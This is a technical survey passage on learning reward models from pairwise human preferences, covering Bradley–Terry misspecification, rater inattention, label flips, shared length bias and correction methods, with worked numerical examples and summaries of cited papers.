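Sun and colleagues argue that the order is all a reward model needs for choosing among answers. They call a learned reward r̂ order consistent if, for any two distinct answers with true rewards r₁ and r₂,

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

The true rewards are unknown, so they propose maximising agreement with raters' labels instead. Their assumption is stricter than Manski's, since the probability ξ that a rater is right depends only on the size of the gap. They then bound how often the model orders pairs correctly. Suppose the model agrees with at least a share 1 − δε of the labels, where δ is between 0 and 1 and ε is below 3/20. For at least a share 1 − δ of gaps, weighted by how often they occur, its accuracy on clean labels is at least

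(1 − ε)ξ² + ε(1 − ξ)²

The premise requires agreement above 85%, but no model can agree with fresh labels more often than the clean labels do, which is how often raters are right. In the example with β²s² = 1, raters are right about 73% of the time, so even a perfect reward model does not satisfy the premise. With β²s² = 10, the maximum agreement rises to 88.3%. The premise can then hold, but only if δ is at least 0.78, so the guarantee covers at most 22% of pairs.

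A second part of the theorem guarantees overall accuracy of at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ, where κ is the share of pairs on which raters fall below a required accuracy. That required accuracy is about 91% at ε = 0.15 and higher for smaller ε. The theorem guarantees better than chance accuracy only if 4ε + δ is below one half, which forces δε below 1/64. The model would then have to agree with more than 98.4% of the labels.

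If raters label a pair correctly with probability ξ, a model that orders the pair correctly agrees with a fresh label with probability ξ, and a model that misorders it agrees with probability 1 − ξ. Misordering the pair therefore lowers expected agreement on it by 2ξ − 1. This limits how many pairs a model can misorder, given how far its agreement falls below the ceiling, which is the agreement a model would reach by ordering every pair correctly. If the ceiling is 72.5% and the model reaches 71.5%, then at most 2% of all pairs can be ones that the model misorders and raters label correctly at least 75% of the time. The same shortfall allows many more mistakes on pairs where raters barely beat chance. Using this bound requires an estimate of the ceiling, which a dataset with one label per pair does not provide.

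Sun and colleagues also propose replacing the Bradley–Terry fit with an ordinary classifier. The classifier takes a single answer as input, without the answer it competed against, and predicts whether raters chose it. The log-odds of being chosen serve as the reward. When each answer has its own separate score, this method again ranks answers by average win rate. In the three-argument example, B wins 74% of its comparisons and A wins 55.5%, so the classifier also ranks B first.

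### The cost of learning the order near a tie

Putting the expected majority two standard errors from a tie takes about 1/(p − ½)² votes. For raters who follow Bradley–Terry with β = 1, this is roughly 16/Δ² when the gap Δ is small, so halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed.

| Reward gap | Choice probability | Votes for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 67 |
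| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 160,000 |

When noise depends only on the reward gap, the pairs that need the most labels are those where a mistake loses little reward. This is no longer guaranteed when noise also varies between pairs for other reasons. If only 51% of raters spotted a dangerous dose, confirming the majority would take 10,000 votes even though the reward gap was huge.

A bounded-noise condition limits the number of votes each pair needs by keeping every pair's error rate below a fixed level under one half. If no error rate exceeds 40%, for instance, 100 votes are enough for any pair. But the error rates of Bradley–Terry raters exceed any such limit on pairs close enough to a tie.

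The Tsybakov noise condition, a margin condition, allows pairs with error rates near one half but limits how common they are. For every t up to one half, the share of pairs with an error rate of at least ½ − t must be at most A·t^(α/(1−α)), where A and α are constants. With α = ½, the limit is proportional to t. Bradley–Terry raters meet this condition if the scaled gaps are Gaussian with variance 2. About 11% of pairs then have an error rate above 45%, and 2.3% have one above 49%. Misordering every pair with an error rate above 49% would lower a model's accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points.

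Ge and colleagues combine the Tsybakov condition with an assumption that the features of the compared answers are spread out, without sharp concentrations or heavy tails. The number of labels needed to predict most clean labels then grows only polynomially with the number of features and the desired accuracy. They derive the Tsybakov condition from a shared link function, but the learning algorithm they borrow requires only the condition itself, so each pair can have its own error rate.

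A model can predict the order of answers well without recovering the weights. Ge and colleagues give an example with non-negative weights in which the second answer is better on every feature in every pair. Raters who make no errors always choose the second answer, whatever the weights are, so their labels contain no information about the weights. If raters' choices followed a known Bradley–Terry curve, the size of each majority would still help determine the weights.

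Choosing which pairs to compare solves this problem. For raters who make no errors, Ge and colleagues use a binary search in which each new pair tests a trade-off near the middle of the remaining range, and the label rules out roughly half of that range. With m features and a target error of ε in the weights, this takes on the order of m·log(√m/ε) comparisons, if someone can construct answers with the required features.

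One search method handles noisy raters by repeating each comparison many times and stopping the search along a direction when the vote is too close to call, because a close vote indicates a small reward gap. That inference requires a known link function shared by all pairs. When noise varies from pair to pair, a close vote can also come from a large gap that raters cannot see, and the search may stop in the wrong place.

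### When the majority is wrong

The results so far require the error rate to stay below one half. If 60% of raters prefer the worse of two answers, perhaps because they share a taste for confident prose, their votes look the same as if that answer were better and 60% of raters had judged correctly. Collecting more votes would then only increase confidence in the wrong order.

A known bias can sometimes be corrected. Manski and Thompson show that maximum score also works with a cutoff other than one half. If raters choose the answer shown first 60% of the time when two answers are equally good, a developer can require that more than 60% choose it before concluding that it is better. The cutoff must be known and the same for every pair.

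An unknown bias also changes the weights recovered for a linear reward. Suppose one point of accuracy is worth two points of brevity, but most raters act as if it were worth four. The majority label is then wrong on every pair where one response gives up between two and four points of brevity for each point of accuracy it gains, and the maximum score estimator returns a ratio of four.

Wrong majorities sometimes produce a cycle, for example when 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. At least one of these majorities must be wrong, but the labels do not show which. If the wrong majorities create no cycle, some reward function fits all the choice probabilities perfectly while ranking the affected pairs in the wrong order.

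## What a Bradley–Terry fit returns when its error curve is wrong

Most developers fit a Bradley–Terry model without knowing how their raters err. If the raters' errors don't follow the logistic curve the model assumes, the model is misspecified, and its scores converge to values other than the true rewards as labels accumulate.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Suppose a share p of raters prefers the first answer of a pair, and the model predicts a share q.

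1. The average loss on the pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).
2. This is the sum of two parts. One is the entropy of p, which depends only on the raters. The other is the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).
3. Training averages this over all pairs, and a pair counts in proportion to how often raters compare it. The scores can't change the entropy, so minimising the loss means minimising the weighted average of the KL divergences.

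Pukdee and colleagues prove in general that the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities, as measured by KL divergence weighted by comparison frequency. If some set of scores reproduces every choice probability, the divergence can reach zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the weights determine how the fit balances errors on some pairs against errors on others, so the same raters can produce different scores if developers choose different pairs for them to compare.

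KL divergence also penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. If 90% of raters prefer an answer, predicting 99% adds 0.144 to the average loss, while predicting 81% adds only 0.031. A few surprising votes can therefore sharply reduce a large fitted gap.

When preferences are cyclic, a Bradley–Terry fit can converge and still mispredict every pair. Suppose three answers are equally good, but 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Each answer wins half its comparisons, so the closest model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More labels make the score estimates more precise, but the predictions stay 20 percentage points off.

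Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem with cycles of this kind. They started with 16 artificial items whose choice probabilities followed Bradley–Terry exactly, then shifted the probabilities around loops of three items. Each item's chance of winning rose against one neighbour and fell by the same amount against the other, so the best-fitting scores stayed the same. They trained a small neural network separately on labels from the original and the altered probabilities, using five random seeds for each.

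| Labels | Error in scores, original | Error in scores, altered | Error in choice probabilities, original | Error in choice probabilities, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The scores approached the same target equally well with and without cycles in the data, but the predicted choice probabilities stayed much further from the truth when there were cycles. That error was still falling at the largest sample size, so it may level off somewhat below 6.6 points. The experiment supports the claim about where the fit converges, but it can't show how far that point usually lies from the true rewards, because the design made them the same.

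Comparing every pair equally often does not remove the problem, for reasons that Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) explain in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. When every pair is covered, the log-odds split uniquely into differences between scores and a leftover cyclic part. If raters reported numerical differences, a balanced design would let a misspecified fit recover the score differences. With binary choices, the fit matches probabilities, which come from passing the log-odds through the logistic curve, so a balanced design no longer guarantees that recovery.

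In the earlier example of the long proof (A), the subtly flawed argument (B) and the obviously mistaken one (C), the score part of the log-odds puts B at 3.19 and A at 1.82, relative to C. The Bradley–Terry fit puts B at 1.67 and A at 1.09.

### Raters who sometimes choose at random

A less exotic departure from the logistic curve is the lapse of attention described earlier. Suppose raters follow Bradley–Terry with β = 1 on 80% of comparisons and pick at random on the other 20%. The choice probability is then

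0.1 + 0.8σ(Δ)

The noise is still gap-dependent. If raters compare only one pair, the fitted gap is the log-odds of this probability.

| True gap | Choice probability | Fitted gap | Fitted gap as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.0% | 0.08 | 80% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 0.78 | 78% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 1.42 | 71% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 1.83 | 61% |
| 6 | 89.8% | 2.18 | 36% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 2.20 | 22% |

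No directly fitted gap can exceed log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, because random choices give even a terrible answer 10% of the votes. Unlike lower rater sensitivity, inattention also changes the ratios of the gaps, so the fit makes a gap of 6 only 1.2 times as large as a gap of 3. Gaussian rater errors have the opposite effect and stretch large gaps relative to small ones. If raters follow the Thurstone model, the fit turns gaps of 1, 2 and 4 standard deviations into 1.67, 3.76 and 10.4.

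Compression can also put answers in the wrong order, even when the majority of raters is right about every pair. Suppose four answers have true rewards D = 0, C = 3, B = 5 and A = 6, and raters compare only D with C, C with B, and D with A.

1. The gap of 3 between D and C becomes 1.83, so C scores 1.83 if D is set to 0.
2. The gap of 2 between C and B becomes 1.42, so B scores 3.25.
3. The gap of 6 between D and A becomes 2.18, so A scores 2.18.

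The fit ranks B above A and predicts that 75% of raters would prefer B, but in a direct comparison 68% would prefer A. The fit overrates B relative to A because compression shrinks A's single large step more than B's two moderate ones.

Ordinary validation wouldn't reveal the mistake. The three compared pairs form no loop, so the fitted scores reproduce all three choice probabilities exactly, and new labels on the same pairs would match them. Comparing A and B directly would help. The fit puts them in the correct order once there are about 21 comparisons between them for every 100 of each of the other pairs. With equal numbers for every pair, it would give A 3.04 and B 2.51.

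A similar distortion occurs in reward models whenever different kinds of answers are compared with different kinds of alternatives. If a dataset mostly pairs excellent proofs with nonsense and decent summaries with slightly worse ones, a few careless votes will lower the proofs' scores much more than the summaries'. Methods that estimate the link function, such as those Kallus tested, avoid the logistic assumption that causes the distortion. They still need comparisons varied enough to estimate the curve, and three pairs are far too few.

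### Raters who want different things

When labelers are inattentive, they still share the same true reward. In a mixed population, each person may follow Bradley–Terry exactly but with different rewards, and the pooled choice probabilities generally don't fit the model.

Suppose 60% of raters assign a reward of 6 to answer A, 3 to B and 0 to C, and the other 40% assign 0 to A, 6 to B and 3 to C.

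| Pair | First group | Second group | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 95.3% | 0.2% | 57.3% |
| B against C | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| A against C | 99.8% | 4.7% | 61.7% |

Under Bradley–Terry, the first two pooled figures would imply that 96.4% prefer A to C, but only 61.7% do. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit gives B a score of 1.44, A 1.16 and C 0. It ranks B first because B wins 69% of its comparisons and A wins 59.5%, even though a majority prefers A to both B and C.

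Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) proved that Bradley–Terry training also ranks answers by Borda score when it pools labels across "hidden contexts". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a hidden context as anything unrecorded that changes the label, such as the type of rater, the instructions or the situation. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates a simplified version of the theorem, which assumes unlimited data on every pair of answers.

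Later papers mostly accept the theorem and debate its consequences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats the theorem as a warning, because the ranking can fail to put a Condorcet winner first, such as A in this example. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* cautions that real training obscures the voting rule, because raters compare only a sparse sample of pairs and a single parametric reward function has to cover all prompts and answers.

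The first of these caveats matters even for pairs on which every context agrees, which is where *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the theorem. If everyone gives A a higher reward than B, then A does better than B against any other answer, so A has the higher Borda score and stays above B after pooling. The inattentive raters above also all give A a higher reward than B, but they compared only three of the six possible pairs, and the fit reversed A and B.

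In the two-group example, ranking B first is defensible. B's average reward across the population is 4.2 and A's is 3.6, if the two groups' rewards are comparable. But the fit doesn't maximise average reward in general, because it averages choice probabilities, which barely change as a strong preference gets stronger. Suppose 80% of people prefer A by 0.5 and 20% prefer B by 50. B's average reward is then 9.6 higher than A's, but the labels split almost evenly, with 49.8% for A. The split would be almost the same if the minority preferred B by 10 instead of 50.

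Modelling raters separately solves part of the problem. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes variants of Bradley–Terry in which each rater u has a personal sensitivity γ_u, so the choice probability is σ(γ_u Δ). These models give less weight to inconsistent raters, which suits a pool that mixes experts with careless workers. They require a record of who labelled what, and they still assume the same rewards for everyone. A person who consistently disagrees with the majority can therefore look unreliable, and the model may give their labels less weight.

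### When small errors in the rater model matter

The assumed curve in the inattention example was clearly wrong. No model of human choice is exact, so it also matters whether a nearly correct one always gives nearly correct rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for demonstrations, where a learner infers the reward from a person's actions. They measured the error in the human model by KL divergence and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

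Their first result is that, when actions are continuous, a model of human behaviour can be almost exactly right and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible human whose behaviour is as close to the model as desired in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error greater than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. If candidate rewards can be arbitrarily far apart, the error can be arbitrarily large.

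The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. These few points make up almost none of the continuous range of actions, so the KL divergence stays tiny, but they are where the learner evaluates its model. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

Even when raters choose between two answers rather than from a continuous range of actions, small errors in the model of their choices can cause large errors in the inferred reward where the logistic curve is nearly flat. If Bradley–Terry predicts that 99.9% of raters will pick the better answer but only 99% do, the KL divergence is 0.014 and the fitted reward gap is 2.3 too small. If it predicts 99.99% but only 99.9% do, the divergence is ten times smaller, but the fitted gap is still 2.3 too small.

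The second result bounds the error in the reward parameters. It assumes strong log-concavity, meaning that the log-probability of each action curves downward in those parameters by at least some amount c everywhere. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so improving the human model is worthwhile.

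For a Bradley–Terry choice, the curvature with respect to the gap is p(1 − p). It is at least 0.197 if gaps never exceed 1, but can fall to 0.0025 if they reach 6, which makes the bound about 80 times weaker. Inattentive raters violate the assumption once gaps are large, because their log-probability of picking a worse answer levels off at log 0.1 instead of falling ever more steeply as that answer gets worse. The log of their curve, 0.1 + 0.8σ(Δ), is convex, not concave, for any answer that is worse than its rival by more than 1.1. Any error rate that levels off above zero causes the same problem if gaps can be arbitrarily large.

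Hong and colleagues also ran experiments on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and human demonstrations. In these experiments, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They object that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of reward error, because doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing which answer is best, while a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly tied answers. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume the data determine a unique reward, which is rarely true, and leave open whether log-concavity usually holds.

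Skalse and Abate use a different measure, based on how much an agent could lose by optimising the wrong reward, and find that the standard models of behaviour tolerate some errors but not others. Even slightly wrong assumptions about how a person discounts the future, or about how actions change the environment, can make the inferred reward very inaccurate. Comparisons between single chatbot answers involve neither assumption, but the examples above fit the broader conclusion that the kind of error matters as well as its size. Lower sensitivity rescales the rewards harmlessly, while inattention can reverse them.

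### Correcting for a known flip rate

Developers who know how their labels go wrong can include those errors in the loss. The inattentive raters are a simple case, since choosing at random 20% of the time has the same effect as following Bradley–Terry and then randomly flipping τ = 10% of the labels.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compare several such losses for DPO. Let d be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 under the name cDPO, replaces the usual loss with

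−(1 − τ) log σ(d) − τ log σ(−d)

Smoothing stops a single label from driving two scores apart without limit. With τ = 10%, the loss on one label is lowest at a score gap of d = 2.20. But smoothing adds to the effect of the flips rather than undoing it. The flips have already moved the raters' choice probabilities towards 50%, and the smoothed loss moves the target further towards 50% by the same rule.

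Another loss, rDPO, by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), reverses the sign of the second term and rescales:

[ −(1 − τ) log σ(d) + τ log σ(−d) ] / (1 − 2τ)

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped labels. With unlimited labels on a pair and the correct τ, minimizing it recovers the pair's true gap.

| True gap | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | rDPO |
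|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.32 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.51 | 6 |

At large gaps, the correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed τ. At a true gap of 6, assuming τ = 5% gives a fitted gap of 2.79, while assuming 11% gives an infinite one, because no gap could produce the observed majority of 89.8% at that τ. With only one label per pair, rDPO also keeps raising the chosen answer's score, however far ahead it already is. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing τ accurately and pooling many labels. Smoothing is more stable but estimates the gaps less accurately.

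### Flip rates that differ between pairs

Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed flip rate is unrealistic because the chance of an error depends on what the rater is reading. Their method, FA-DPO, assumes that raters first choose according to Bradley–Terry, and that something external, such as a distraction, then flips the label with a probability ε that depends on the pair.

A logistic regression predicts ε from the answers' lengths, how predictable they are under the language model, and the model's current reward scores. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model. A label with ε = 0.5 has no influence, and the method treats any label with ε above 0.5 as reversed.

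Two theorems support FA-DPO, but each assumes what the other is meant to provide. The first states that if the flip rates are known, training on flipped labels leads to the same model as training on unflipped ones. The second states that if the reward is already accurate, the regression converges quickly to the correct flip rates.

Neither establishes that labels alone can determine both the preferences and the flip rates. As with posterior-dependent noise, different combinations of the two can produce the same observed choices. FA-DPO allows flip rates above one half, so a 70% majority for the shorter of two answers could come from raters who favour the longer one 90% of the time, with three quarters of the labels flipped. Only the restrictions on the two models can rule this out, and a flexible reward model imposes few restrictions.

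The experiments show large gains against simulated label flips. Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open-weight model, on UltraFeedback and measured how often it ranked unaltered test pairs correctly. The test set excluded pairs with nearly equal ratings.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
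| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

This test favours FA-DPO. The simulation gave each pair a flip probability based on the same kinds of features the method uses, then flipped every label whose probability was above 0.8 and no others. The wrong labels therefore formed a recognisable group with no correct labels in it, and a method that finds the group can reverse all of it. Uniform corrections can't do this because they assume that flips are spread evenly. In human labels on close pairs, by contrast, right and wrong labels are mixed together.

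Starting conditions also mattered. In a test on another dataset with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% when the flip model was trained on its own first, and 77% to 85% when it wasn't. One would expect this difference if several combinations of rewards and flip rates fit the labels similarly well.

The row with no added flips is more relevant to practice. In that row, FA-DPO ranked test pairs better than ordinary DPO by 4.8 percentage points. But when a stronger language model judged the trained models' answers, their win rates against the starting model were almost the same, 66.9% and 67.0%. FA-DPO also can't represent a shared preference for longer answers as an error, because its features ignore which of the two answers is longer.

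### Leaving out suspicious labels

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, a method that tries to filter out wrong labels without modelling how they arise. It uses single answers labelled good or bad rather than pairs. It assumes that answers with similar meanings deserve similar rewards, so a label that contradicts the labels of similar answers is probably wrong.

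SelectiveRM uses optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here the collections are the labelled answers and the reward model's predictions. The mismatch of a pair is the distance between the two answers' embeddings plus the disagreement between the label and the prediction. Only a fraction κ of the total has to be matched, so the labels with the largest mismatch drop out, and the reward model trains on the rest. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the share of wrong labels, which they estimate with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained classifier gives low probability.

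| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These percentages are not rater error rates. HH-RLHF and SHP consist of choices between two answers, so a mediocre answer is chosen when the other is terrible and rejected when the other is good. A classifier that sees one answer at a time will assign low probabilities to many of these labels even if every rater was right. The other three datasets include ratings of individual answers, which suit the program better.

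The theory bounds the reward model's error on the answers the filter keeps by the matching cost plus a term for the remaining wrong labels. It gives no guarantee for the answers left out. Pan and colleagues argue that filtering makes the second term much smaller because wrong labels have a high matching cost. This argument holds only if similar answers mostly have correct labels, and they acknowledge that this premise may fail when errors are systematic.

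In the main experiment, 20% of the labels in each class were flipped at random. SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 competing methods reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so most of the improvement doesn't require optimal transport. Language models trained with the filtered reward also did better on three safety benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on one and from 21.7% to 26.8% on another.

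These results support using the filter against random flips, although Pan and colleagues designed it for errors that depend on the content. The results don't test errors that become more common as answers get closer in quality, where filtering could do harm. On the ibuprofen question, a Bradley–Terry fit estimates a gap of about 1 because 27% of the votes went to the worse answer. If a filter removed all those votes as errors, the remaining votes would be unanimous and the estimated gap would be infinite.

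## Systematic bias on hard comparisons and misplaced confidence

Inattention and random flips pull choice probabilities towards 50%, but a bias that raters share pulls them towards one answer and can make the majority wrong on a close pair. The usual example is a preference for long answers, which many people take to be careful even when the extra text adds nothing.

### A push toward one answer

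We can model such a rater by adding a push b to the log-odds:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(βΔ + b)

A positive b favours the first answer and a negative b the second. Suppose β = 1 and raters' preference for longer answers gives b a magnitude of 1.2. If the better answer is shorter, a share σ(Δ − 1.2) of raters picks it.

| True gap | Choose the better answer, no push | Better answer is shorter | Better answer is longer |
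|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 25.0% | 78.6% |
| 0.4 | 59.9% | 31.0% | 83.2% |
| 1.2 | 76.9% | 50.0% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 85.8% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |

When length favours the worse answer, the majority prefers that answer at every reward gap below b/β, which is 1.2 here. At a gap of 3, the same length bias lowers the better answer's share of the votes by less than ten percentage points.

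Averaging accuracy over all pairs nearly hides the bias. If the longer answer is better half the time, raters are right on 57.1% of pairs with a gap of 0.4, compared with 59.9% without the bias. At a gap of 3, they are right on 92.2%, compared with 95.3%. A plot of accuracy against the gap would look like ordinary gap-dependent noise from slightly less sensitive raters. Detecting the bias requires separating the pairs where the longer answer is better from those where it is worse.

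### Hard material and expert raters

Xing gives a reason to expect this formula, based on the economics of limited attention. Suppose a rater weighs the benefit of choosing well against the effort of finding out, which is κ per unit of information. The rater's best strategy is to pick each answer with a probability proportional to the product of e^(payoff/κ) and the rater's overall tendency to pick that answer, averaged over everything the evidence might show. The log-odds are then the log ratio of the two tendencies plus the difference in payoff divided by κ. The sensitivity β is therefore 1/κ, and the push is the log ratio, which reflects the habit the rater falls back on when checking takes too much effort. Xing treats this as motivation for the formula, not as proof that people follow it.

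Errors in a long proof take effort to find, so β should be lower there. With β = 0.2 and the same length bias of 1.2, most raters pick the worse answer whenever the gap is below 6. At a gap of 3, only 35% pick the better answer, compared with 86% on the easier material. As β approaches zero, that share approaches 23% at any gap, and the labels reflect only the raters' preference for length.

Expert raters help by raising β, but that alone doesn't remove the bias. An expert with β = 2 who likes length as much as everyone else is usually right at gaps above 0.6, but picks the better answer only 40% of the time at a gap of 0.4. Getting the closest pairs right requires experts who don't share the bias. That is plausible for a pharmacist checking a dose, but less so for the same pharmacist judging which answer sounds more thorough. Xing leaves to future experiments the question of how evaluation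 time, access to information and AI assistance change what human comparisons reveal.

### Confidence about raters and confidence about quality

When the true reward gap is 0.4, the biased raters prefer the worse answer 69% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fit to their votes scores that answer 0.8 higher than the better one, and so predicts that 69% of raters will prefer it. The reward model is perfectly calibrated to rater choices on this pair but wrong about the clean label.

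Calibration to raters' choices differs from calibration to clean labels even when raters have no bias. At a true reward gap of 1, a model calibrated to unbiased raters' choices gives the better answer a probability of 73%, although that answer is certainly better. The model therefore looks underconfident when measured against clean labels. A bias shared by raters makes it overconfident on some pairs and more underconfident on others, and these errors can cancel when averaged across pairs.

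When two answers differ in length and the biased reward model gives one a lead of 0.8, whether the model is right depends on which answer it favours. If it favours the longer answer, it is always wrong, because the shorter one is truly better by 0.4. If it favours the shorter answer, it is always right, because that answer is truly better by 2. If the model favoured the longer answer in 31% of these pairs, the favoured answer would be better exactly 69% of the time, and the model would appear calibrated to clean labels as well. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, describe the same effect in weather forecasts. If it rains on 20% of the days given a 30% chance of rain in one season and on 40% of such days in another, the forecasts are right on average but wrong in both seasons.

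As with any wrong majority, more labels from the same raters only remove the remaining doubt.

| Labels on the pair | Expected fitted gap | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.8 | −2.1 to 0.5 |
| 100 | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.4 |
| 10,000 | −0.8 | −0.84 to −0.76 |

The interval contains the true gap of 0.4 with ten labels but not with a hundred. Majority voting also becomes less accurate with more raters. The worse answer wins 82% of majority votes with five raters and 98% with twenty-five.

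Checks on agreement between raters can even favour the biased pool. On this pair, two biased raters agree 57% of the time and two unbiased ones 52%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about the conditions of annotation work, suggesting that sustained stress could shift what raters reward. Effects that vary independently around a stable preference would average out, but a persistent shift in one direction, from stress or any other shared cause, would survive averaging even if every rater judged independently. They propose an audit but present no rater data, so whether stress has this effect is an open question.

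### When the bias merges with the reward

Whether a bias can be detected from the labels depends on its form. Suppose each answer has its own score c, perhaps 1.2 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and the bias is the difference between the two scores, b = c₁ − c₂.

1. The log-odds are βΔ + b = β(r₁ − r₂) + c₁ − c₂.
2. Regrouping by answer gives (βr₁ + c₁) − (βr₂ + c₂).
3. This is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards βr + c. The biased raters produce exactly the same choice probabilities as unbiased raters for whom βr + c is the true reward.

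For example, let A be short and correct with a true reward of 1, B long and flawed with 0.6, and C short and poor with 0. Raters prefer A to B 31% of the time, B to C 86% and A to C 73%. The log-odds are −0.8, 1.8 and 1.0. The first two add up to the third, so scores of 1, 1.8 and 0 for A, B and C fit every probability. Nothing in the data distinguishes raters misled by length from raters who have good reason to value B at 1.8.

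Unless we restrict the bias scores c, any reward function v can explain the same labels if we replace c with βr + c − v. Xing proves a version of this result and notes that neither a larger neural network nor a Bayesian prior resolves the ambiguity without some assumption that separates reward from bias. Replacing the logistic curve doesn't help either, because the reward and the bias enter any link function as a single sum.

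*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a teacher with a systematic bias. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 random features, and the teacher uses the same weights plus a random unit vector multiplied by μ. The true weight vector typically has a length of about 4.5, so μ = 1 reverses the order of about 7% of pairs, mostly those with close true rewards. Unlimited labels from the teacher would determine its weights precisely but not the size of μ.

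A bias toward whichever answer appears first is easier to correct because it depends on the order of the answers. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the two log-odds cancels it.

### Bias terms and verified answers

Adding bias terms to the model can separate raters from one another. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of mental-health questions annotated by clinicians, uses a Bradley–Terry model with an offset and a slope for each annotator. It limits the offsets to between −3 and 3 and the slopes to between 0.5 and 2, to remove some noise while preserving most real differences of opinion.

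Rater-specific terms can't reveal a bias that all raters share. Let c_u be the weight that rater u gives to length. The labels determine βr + c_u × length for each rater, and so the difference between any two raters' weights. But adding 1 to every c_u and subtracting length from βr changes none of the choice probabilities, so the model has to assume something about the average rater, such as that the average bias is zero. Asking the same raters again wouldn't test this assumption, because a persistent preference can still be a mistake. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that repeated judgements, together with an option to abstain, can separate persistent disagreement from choices that raters made only because they had to.

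A developer can detect the bias using pairs for which a unit test or a worked solution establishes the correct answer. In the running example, a long answer is truly better than a short one only when its fitted lead exceeds 1.2, rather than 0. Verified pairs with fitted leads on either side of 1.2 locate this cutoff, and the developer can then subtract 1.2 from every long answer's score.

This remedy assumes that the push is the same where nobody can verify the answers as where someone can. Differences in β do no harm, because the better answer always has the larger βr and the cutoff stays at b, but a different push would move the cutoff. Raters may well rely less on length when they judge a program they can run than when they judge an essay on the causes of a war.

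Even an approximate correction can help. If the true push is 1.2 and the developer subtracts 0.9, the remaining push of 0.3 reverses only pairs with gaps below 0.3. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found something similar in simulations where a learner infers rewards from the actions of simulated people who are short-sighted, over-optimistic or biased in other ways. Treating these people as merely noisy could give worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than a model that assumed only noise. But the researchers knew the type of bias because they had built it in, and a developer with ordinary preference labels doesn't know which type the labels contain.

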